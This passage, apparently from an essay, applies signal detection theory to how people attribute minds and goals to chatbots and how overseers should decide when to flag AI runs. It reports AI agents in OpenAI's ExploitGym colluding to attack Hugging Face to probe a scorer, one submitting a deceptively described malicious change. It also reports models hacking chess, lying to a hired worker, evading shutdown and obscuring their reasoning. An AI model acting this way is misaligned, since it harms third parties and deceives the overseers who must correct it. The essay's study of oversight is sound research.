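| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video raised the ratings, and the others did not change them. Five of the capacities came up in the companion video, but the effect remained when Chen and colleagues left these out, so viewers did more than repeat what they had heard. However, viewers may have given the answers they thought were expected, and the researchers measured only the immediate effect.

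The ratings also show no sign of a default tendency to see purposes wherever possible, at least in what people say about language models. Chen and colleagues' statistical analysis put having intentions, free will and beliefs in the emotional group, where ratings without the companion video averaged 1.62, close to the bottom of the scale. These adults readily credited language models with memory and reasoning, but most said the models had little or nothing like an intention.

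Macrine could reply that a questionnaire records what people believe on reflection, while her theory concerns how they react during a conversation. She proposes an experiment comparing two systems that use the same model. One would communicate only in text, and the other would have a synthetic voice and use the word "I". All participants would first confirm that they believe neither system is conscious. If she is right, their stated beliefs about the two systems would barely differ, but they would excuse the speaking system's errors sooner and tell it more about themselves.

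Nobody seems to have run this experiment. The closest result she reports is from a study of 2,165 people, in which a synthetic voice made a language model seem more humanlike and its information seem more accurate. That supports her claim that such cues matter. But humanlikeness ratings are stated judgements, so the study doesn't show that people react to a voice while believing that nothing has changed.

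Chen and colleagues' second study, with 604 people in August 2025, did measure behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of "Theta", a fictitious system whose replies the researchers had prepared. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but participants gave the same answer as Theta about three-quarters of the time whichever video they had watched. The messages therefore changed stated beliefs much more than reliance. Macrine expects this kind of difference between belief and behaviour, but the result supports her theory only weakly, because a person can accept a factual answer from a program without sensing anyone behind it, just as people accept a calculator's answer.

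The same data fit poorly with her claim that the reaction grows with better systems and more exposure. For the ten capacities in both studies, average ratings fell from 3.86 in 2024 to 3.70 in 2025. Ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while those of emotional capacities barely changed. The samples differed, because Chen and colleagues screened people by their knowledge of AI in 2024 and by their use of language models in 2025. Macrine does cite a study in which frequent users were more likely to think ChatGPT was conscious. But people who sense a mind in a chatbot may use it more, so the correlation doesn't show that use creates the impression.

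Culture may also shape what people attribute to machines. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Spatola and colleagues in which people interpreted scenes of humans and robots together. Participants with stronger animistic beliefs, such as that objects have spirits, were more inclined to interpret the robots as humanlike. Among East Asian participants, these beliefs went with attributing thought but not emotion to robots, while among Western participants they went with attributing emotion but not thought. An inherited bias shared by all humans would not predict this difference, although such a bias could still underlie it.

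### Belief and make-believe

Someone who tells a chatbot that she missed it may not believe it has feelings. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, describe such exchanges as an elaborate pretence in which people imagine that the artificial agent has a life of its own, including what it does while nobody is looking.

Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, extended this view in "Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2026). According to the abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he questions whether a digital system could have mental states that seem to depend on a living body, and argues that users often treat such a system as a fictional character. Unlike readers of a novel, users take part in this fiction, help to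 create it and mix it with facts about the real world.

As evidence, Roberts points out in the University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* that people have few qualms about switching a chatbot off or wiping its memory, and don't worry that it is lonely in their absence. This is a general observation about behaviour, which he did not measure, so Neuroscience News overstates it by writing that users suffer "zero moral guilt".

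People set mousetraps without doubting that mice have goals, so a lack of guilt about ending something doesn't show that a person sees no agent there. She may just give its interests little weight. Roberts needs evidence about what users think the chatbot is, as well as how they treat it.

If he is right about many users, their talk of what a chatbot wants is not a false alarm. They are like a walker who steps back from a rustle while thinking it is probably the wind. Researchers who count sentences such as "it wants to help me" as over-attribution would then overestimate the bias, and evolutionary explanations would be explaining a mistake that these users don't make.

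Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, uses pretence to answer the different question of how people can learn from a chatbot if its words mean nothing. He argues that the words are literally meaningless but meaningful within the make-believe, so people can gain knowledge from them much as they do from a scientific instrument. On this view, a user can sensibly ask what a chatbot "thinks" about a medicine while believing that it has no thoughts.

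But pretence can't explain every case. Lemoine was sincere, and Yun and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults said some AI systems were already sentient. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that the comparison with fiction is illuminating but argues that it doesn't resolve concerns about emotional dependence, exploitation and delusion. Roberts himself warns that a likeable character may persuade people of falsehoods. A user might pretend a chatbot is her friend and still sincerely believe what it tells her about an election.

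Researchers could more easily distinguish pretence from the involuntary reaction Macrine describes if users' errors had consequences. For example, they could tell users of an affectionate chatbot that its instruction to be affectionate is about to be deleted, and pay them for correctly predicting its next reply. Users who had been pretending should expect the warmth to disappear, while users who believed the chatbot cared about them should expect at least some of it to remain. If people predicted a cold reply and were still hurt when it came, that would support Macrine, though not conclusively, since people also cry at films whose endings they know.

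### Danger, expectation and unexplained behaviour

Of the three accounts, a fixed bias towards agents has the least support here. None of these studies compared dangerous systems with harmless ones, so the version in which fear increases detection remains untested for AI. People see minds in chatbots that help them with homework or keep them company, and the message that raised the ratings in Chen and colleagues' study was friendly. A fixed bias also can't explain rapid change by itself. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) reports that attributions of mind to AI have risen strikingly as language models have advanced, far too fast for evolution to be the cause. Better imitation of human talk or a change in what people hear about AI could explain the rise.

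Expectation has the best experimental support, because Chen and colleagues randomly assigned the messages and found the same effect in two samples nine months apart. The effect is modest, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Their study can't show that expectation changes what people perceive during a conversation, which is the subject of Andersen's model. Watching a video about language models having intentions may simply persuade some people that they do.

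The evidence about unexplained behaviour is mixed. If people attribute minds because they lack a simpler explanation, teaching them how language models produce text should reduce the ratings. Chen and colleagues' machine video taught this, but ratings of mental capacities did not fall. It was a weak test, because ratings of intentions were already too low to fall much, the people who watched no video may already have known roughly how the models work, and nothing had happened that called for an explanation. The video did make viewers more alert to contradictions. They agreed with Theta's self-contradictory replies 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants.

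Theta's errors did not make people see more intention in it either. Half of its replies contradicted themselves, which might have made it seem as unpredictable as the gadgets in Waytz and colleagues' experiment. Participants who had already worked with it rated its emotional capacities, including intentions, no higher than participants who had not, and those of them who had watched the companion or tool video rated its cognitive capacities lower. The contradictions had an obvious explanation, that the program makes mistakes, and people may look for a motive only when they lack such an explanation.

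Day's behaviour was harder to explain, because Day changed the subject or pressed a question for reasons participants could not see. When Yun and colleagues revealed its instructions, some participants felt empowered, but others were disenchanted, as though they had noticed a puppet's strings. The explanation account predicts this disenchantment when people learn a simpler cause. But the researchers told everyone, which left no uninformed group for comparison, and with 22 participants the study could only describe reactions.

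## Which errors an overseer of AI should prefer

An overseer is a person who judges from an AI system's behaviour what it was doing and whether to intervene. Overseers have to act on that judgement, whereas someone who wrongly sees a purpose in a companion chatbot need not do anything about it. The reviewer with the log of deleted files must either flag the run for colleagues to look into or let it pass.

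If the program was hiding its mistakes and the reviewer lets it pass, the goal will probably survive into the version that customers use. If it was only clearing space and the reviewer flags it, colleagues waste an afternoon. The miss seems much worse, but whether that justifies a strong lean towards suspicion depends on how many runs involve an unwanted goal.

Suppose that one run in 100 does, that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and that the reviewer's d′ is 1.5, like the walker's. These numbers are as invented as his were. The formula for the best threshold gives

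β* = (0.99/0.01) × (1/100) = 0.99,

so c is ln 0.99/1.5, or about −0.01. The reviewer should have practically no lean. The walker had the same sensitivity and the same costs, but he needed a c of −1.6 because one rustle in ten came from an animal. Unwanted goals are ten times rarer here, and that cancels the difference in costs almost exactly.

In 1,000 runs, this reviewer flags about 8 of the 10 that involve an unwanted goal (a hit rate of 78%) and about 226 of the other 990 (a false-alarm rate of 23%), so only 3% of the flags are correct. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.45 per run. With the walker's criterion, the reviewer would catch two more of the ten goals but raise about 570 more false alarms, and the average loss would rise to 0.81.

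| Runs with an unwanted goal | Harm of a miss | Best c | Hits | False alarms | Correct flags | Loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | −1.61 | 99% | 80% | 12% | 0.82 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | −0.01 | 78% | 23% | 3% | 0.45 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | +1.53 | 22% | 1% | 2% | 0.09 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | −1.54 | 99% | 79% | 1% | 0.89 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | +1.53 | 22% | 1% | 16% | 0.09 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to real oversight. People who think a missed goal could end in catastrophe will put the harm far above 1,000. At 10,000, the reviewer should flag 99% of the innocent runs, so reading the logs would hardly change what happens to those runs. Looking for better evidence would then make more sense than arguing about the criterion. It would also help in the original case, where raising d′ from 1.5 to 3 reduces the loss from 0.45 to 0.13.

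Even when flagging a run is the right decision, it is weak evidence of what the program was doing. A reviewer should flag a run that is 99% likely to be innocent, and can do so while believing that the program was clearing space, just as a walker can step back from a rustle he believes is the wind.

### Costs that build up over many runs

The calculation treats every false alarm as a fixed loss of 1, but false alarms can also affect how carefully later flags are checked. The colleague who checks the 234 flags finds that 226 of them are false alarms. If he grows careless and dismisses one in five of the correct flags, the loss per run rises by about 0.16, or 0.7 for every false alarm. With a loss of 1.7 per false alarm, the reviewer's best c rises to about +0.34, which is a lean towards letting runs pass.

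Developers may also train the system to avoid whatever it did in the flagged runs. About 97 of every 100 such corrections would punish harmless behaviour. The file-clearing program might stop deleting old files, which would make it worse at its job, or it might learn to omit from its log whatever makes reviewers suspicious. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda mention in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that models may learn to obscure their written reasoning when their rewards depend on it. If such concealment lowered the reviewer's d′ from 1.5 to 1, the loss per run would rise from 0.45 to 0.61.

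Repetition also makes a single miss less serious. The walker hears one rustle, while the reviewer may read dozens of runs of the same program. Suppose an unwanted goal shows up in 20 of them. A reviewer with a c of +1.53 catches it in any one run only 22% of the time, but has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of the 20. The same reviewer would flag at least one of 20 runs without the goal only 20% of the time. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they won't be if the same harmless-looking explanation fools the reviewer every time. Still, the harm of 100 applies to missing the goal in every run, so a reviewer who can compare runs has less reason to flag any one of them on weak evidence.

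### Do researchers see too many schemers?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute suspect that people who study AI already lean towards seeing unwanted goals. They compare research on "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

The best-known signing ape, a chimpanzee named Washoe, learned 132 signs in her first few years of training. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and her trainers took this as a new phrase. But they hadn't counted how often she made two unrelated signs in a row, so they couldn't tell how likely the phrase was to occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would become an interpreter, recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that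 the trainers were unconsciously prompting them, and that Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In one widely repeated story, the language model GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online to get past a test that keeps out bots, and lied to him by claiming to be blind. But a researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing. Other researchers reported that models hacked the game when playing chess against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74% of games. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these might just have been bad moves.

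When a model has orders both to finish a task and to shut itself down, it sometimes keeps working, and researchers describe this as avoiding shutdown. A useful control would be to give the model equally contradictory orders about which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavered just as much, the shutdown case would seem menacing because of the story around it, not because of the model's behaviour.

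These examples show that some claims about scheming have other explanations, but not that researchers are biased towards seeing schemers. Summerfield and colleagues chose the cases because the claims were doubtful, and nobody has counted how many real cases researchers have overlooked. Summerfield and colleagues do give reasons to expect a bias, such as the worries that draw people to the field and the small, close-knit group that writes most of the papers. But developers have an interest in finding nothing wrong with their own products, so one can argue from motives for a bias in either direction.

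Summerfield and colleagues expect critics to object that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, improve quickly, and they accept this. Their claim is about the quality of the evidence, and they say that scheming may be possible or even likely in future models.

### Finding out what a program was after

Measuring an overseer's bias toward one kind of error requires cases where the correct answer is known. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have such cases for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

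Misleading behaviour can have several causes. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining gets it outside. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. Only the poker player is clearly deceiving strategically. If the dog kept whining at an owner who obviously didn't believe it, that would suggest habit.

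With language models, it can also be hard to tell whether a false statement is a lie. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard at a secret facility who had to tell the President whether the documents were safe after a breach. It falsely said they were, but added descriptions of its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to fool anybody. In another test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen so persistently that they think the instruction changed its belief about what it was, in which case it wasn't lying.

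Smith and colleagues recommend thinking in terms of beliefs, desires and actions, because someone who knows two of these can often work out the third. People who watch animals can usually assume the animals want food or safety. With a language model, observers are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. So a model that deleted the error record may have wanted space and thought the file was junk, or it may have wanted to look competent and thought the file was evidence against it.

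To test whether the program deletes large files or hides its mistakes, the reviewer's colleagues could repeat the task with an error record too small to be worth deleting, and then with a large old file that contains no evidence of mistakes. A program that deletes large files will spare the small error record, while one that hides its mistakes should delete it. They would need many repetitions, because such programs don't behave the same way every time.

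In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag". About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It was fairly clear that the agents were pursuing some goal, but not which one, so the main risk for investigators was misattribution (naming the wrong goal) rather than over-attribution (seeing a goal where there was none).

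The news site The Decoder reported OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

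Part of their case is that the agents already knew how to compute the flags, having worked it out within hours. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject a flag they had got improperly. Stolen answers would therefore have been little use to them, while the scorer's code might have shown them how to get past it. Some agents had also set up scripts to report how the scorer ran after they submitted their work, which risked failing their own tasks and makes little sense unless they wanted information about the scorer.

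METR's investigators had AI analysts tag every motive they could find in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to choose a main motive, they chose the scorer for around 60 agents and solutions or records for roughly 30. The investigators say the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the tags in detail. They also couldn't run new tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Summerfield and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its behaviour, so the scripts and the flags the agents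 already had are probably stronger evidence than the tags.

What developers should do depends on why agents attack. If agents attack to steal solutions, protecting the solutions better might stop them. If they do it to fool a scorer on impossible tasks, developers should look at the tasks and the scorer.

The incident also suggests that a single base rate for all runs is too crude. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Suppose that 8% of runs involve an impossible task and that one in ten of these shows an unwanted goal, compared with one in 500 of the rest. The overall rate is still about 1%. A reviewer who uses the same criterion for every run loses 0.45 per run on average, while one who uses a criterion of −1.61 for the impossible tasks and +1.07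 for the others loses 0.21.

### Overseers who miss too much

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) extends the approach to monitoring for risks in general. On this view, overseers can monitor well only if the relevant cues reach them in time and they notice and can interpret those cues. Poor training, low motivation and wandering attention all make this harder. Most of these problems lower d′, so they would cause misses even if overseers were not reluctant to suspect the system.

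Research on automation suggests such a reluctance. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists over-reliance and reduced awareness of the situation among the effects of AI on people who make the final decision. But this is indirect evidence about whether overseers under-attribute goals, because a person can accept a wrong answer without any view of the system's goals.

Feedback could also push overseers towards letting runs pass. In the example with 1,000 runs, the reviewer's colleagues soon discover that 226 flags were mistaken. Nobody rechecks the runs that the reviewer let through, so the two missed goals stay hidden, perhaps until something goes wrong. Reviewers who learn only from known mistakes will become less suspicious, whether or not they should.

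METR found a lean of this kind in its AI analysts, which were copies of a model that had taken part in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. One agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The first analyst's report did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analyst, asked to check it, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR's investigators worry that this lean has made their own picture of the agents too charitable.

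An experiment with other AI overseers found the opposite. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews and reject any that broke one of the user's requirements. Each recommendation came either with no account of how the assistant had reached it or with one of three accounts that claimed increasingly thorough checks. The researchers expected that longer accounts might make the overseers gullible, but the overseers caught at least 99% of the errors whatever the account. Longer accounts instead made them reject more correct recommendations. In the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%.

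In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer's explanation was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. When the researchers labelled the reviews, this explanation disappeared and false alarms fell sharply, but those that remained still increased with longer accounts. The effect was concentrated in three of the five models, while the other two barely changed. The errors were also easy to check, because the review that revealed each one was on the screen. An overseer of agents rarely has such decisive evidence about an agent's goal.

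Neither result shows which way AI overseers are generally biased. Models can be too charitable when they summarise long records written from another agent's point of view, and too strict when they check short claims against a list. Companies that use models to read logs would have to measure c for each model and task.

### An experiment with secret instructions

None of these studies measures the criterion human overseers use on runs where the researchers know the agent's goals. Researchers could measure it by asking a narrow question, like whether a chatbot has been instructed to keep its users talking. They could have an AI agent carry out several hundred tasks on a server and, in some of them, secretly instruct it to conceal its errors. Participants would read a page from each log and say whether the agent had the secret instruction.

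Smith and colleagues question whether an agent really deceives when it is acting under instructions. Their doubts would not affect the scoring, but they would limit what the result shows, because an agent told to conceal errors may be clumsier than one that conceals them for its own reasons. The participants' d′ might therefore not carry over to real oversight, though the factors that shift their c are more likely to.

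The researchers would tell participants truthfully whether 10% or 50% of the agents had the instruction. They would deduct either the same amount for both errors or nine times as much for a miss. For a d′ of 1.5, the best criteria are then:

| Agents with the instruction | Both errors cost the same | A miss costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.46 |
| 10% | +1.46 | 0 |

The two zeros are the most informative, because they test whether people let rarity cancel the difference in harm between the two errors. Half of the participants would also read a briefing about programs that had deceived their developers, and the other half would read one of the same length about ordinary software errors. Neither briefing adds information beyond the percentage, so an accurate reviewer should ignore both.

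Before each decision, participants would estimate the probability that the agent had the instruction. The researchers would pay them for either the estimate or the decision, chosen at random, so that nobody would gain by adjusting one to suit the other. In a separate block, participants would look for deletions caused by a faulty disk, in logs that are equally hard to judge.

| Account | Rarity and costs | Briefing about deception | Instructions compared with disk faults |
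|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs with caution | c matches the four best values; costs don't change the estimates | No effect | No difference |
| Fixed bias towards agents | c is too low in all four conditions | Not needed for the bias to appear | Estimates are too high for instructions only |
| Expectation | c depends on how common participants think the instruction is | Estimates rise, most of all for the least clear logs | A briefing about disk faults has the same effect on disk faults |
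| Need for an explanation | Estimates are too high for odd behaviour with no obvious cause | Little effect | Estimates for instructions fall once participants learn a simple cause |
| Complacency | c rises during the session when the instruction is rare | The effect wears off | No difference |

Each participant would read 100 logs. In the 10% condition, only ten of these would contain the instruction, so each person's hit rate would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points. The average across the 60 people in each of the eight conditions would be uncertain by under two points. At a more realistic rate of 1%, every participant would have to read 1,000 logs to see ten with the instruction.

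Such tests are expensive. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and costly tests with people in many settings. Regulators will have to make that choice because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight. A checklist can confirm that somebody read the logs, but not which kind of error that person tends to make.

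### Recording a probability before deciding

Overseers can separate their beliefs from their caution without waiting for this experiment. For each run, they can write down how likely they think an unwanted goal is, and only then decide whether to flag it.

One advantage of a probability over a single flag is that it can guide several decisions. Suppose the reviewer gives the file-clearing program a 3% chance of having hidden its mistakes. If the burden of a closer look is 1 and the harm of a miss is 100, the threshold for a closer look is about 1%, so colleagues should take one. Retraining the program might do harm of 50 if the suspicion is wrong, while leaving a real fault uncorrected does harm of 100. The threshold for retraining is then 50/150, or 33%, so the developers should leave the program as it is.

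A separate record also helps with an objection that Summerfield and colleagues consider. Because scheming could be catastrophic, some people might want researchers to adopt a liberal criterion and count any kind of data as evidence of it, so that developers can act in time. Summerfield and colleagues reply that adjusting one's view of the evidence to the importance of the outcome can lead to groupthink and confirmation bias. The objection is a good argument for early precautions, but developers can take precautions without anyone overrating the evidence. A developer could restrict a system because of a 3% risk while its researchers still reported the risk as 3%.

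Without the number, people can easily mistake a flag for a finding. In the original example, the reviewer flags 78% of the runs with an unwanted goal and 23% of the others. A flag alone therefore multiplies the odds of such a goal by about 3.4, which raises the probability from 1% to roughly 3%. A manager who hears that "the reviewer caught it hiding something" will probably assume a much higher probability. If a second reviewer then reads the log with that claim in mind and agrees, the manager may count the same suspicion twice.

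Few people could tell from a log whether the probability of an unwanted goal is 1% or 0.1%. It may be easier to record how much better the log fits concealment than an ordinary clean-up, and leave the base rate to someone who has figures for each kind of task. If the log fits concealment three times as well, the probability of an unwanted goal is 3% where one run in 100 involves such a goal, and 25% where one in ten does.

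Reviewers may also inflate their estimates to justify flags they have already decided on. Developers can reduce this temptation by having someone else set the threshold, and they can check the estimates by using repeated tests to investigate a random sample of runs. The sample must include unflagged runs. With the numbers above, about one in 340 unflagged runs involves an unwanted goal, so developers would have to investigate several hundred to find one miss.
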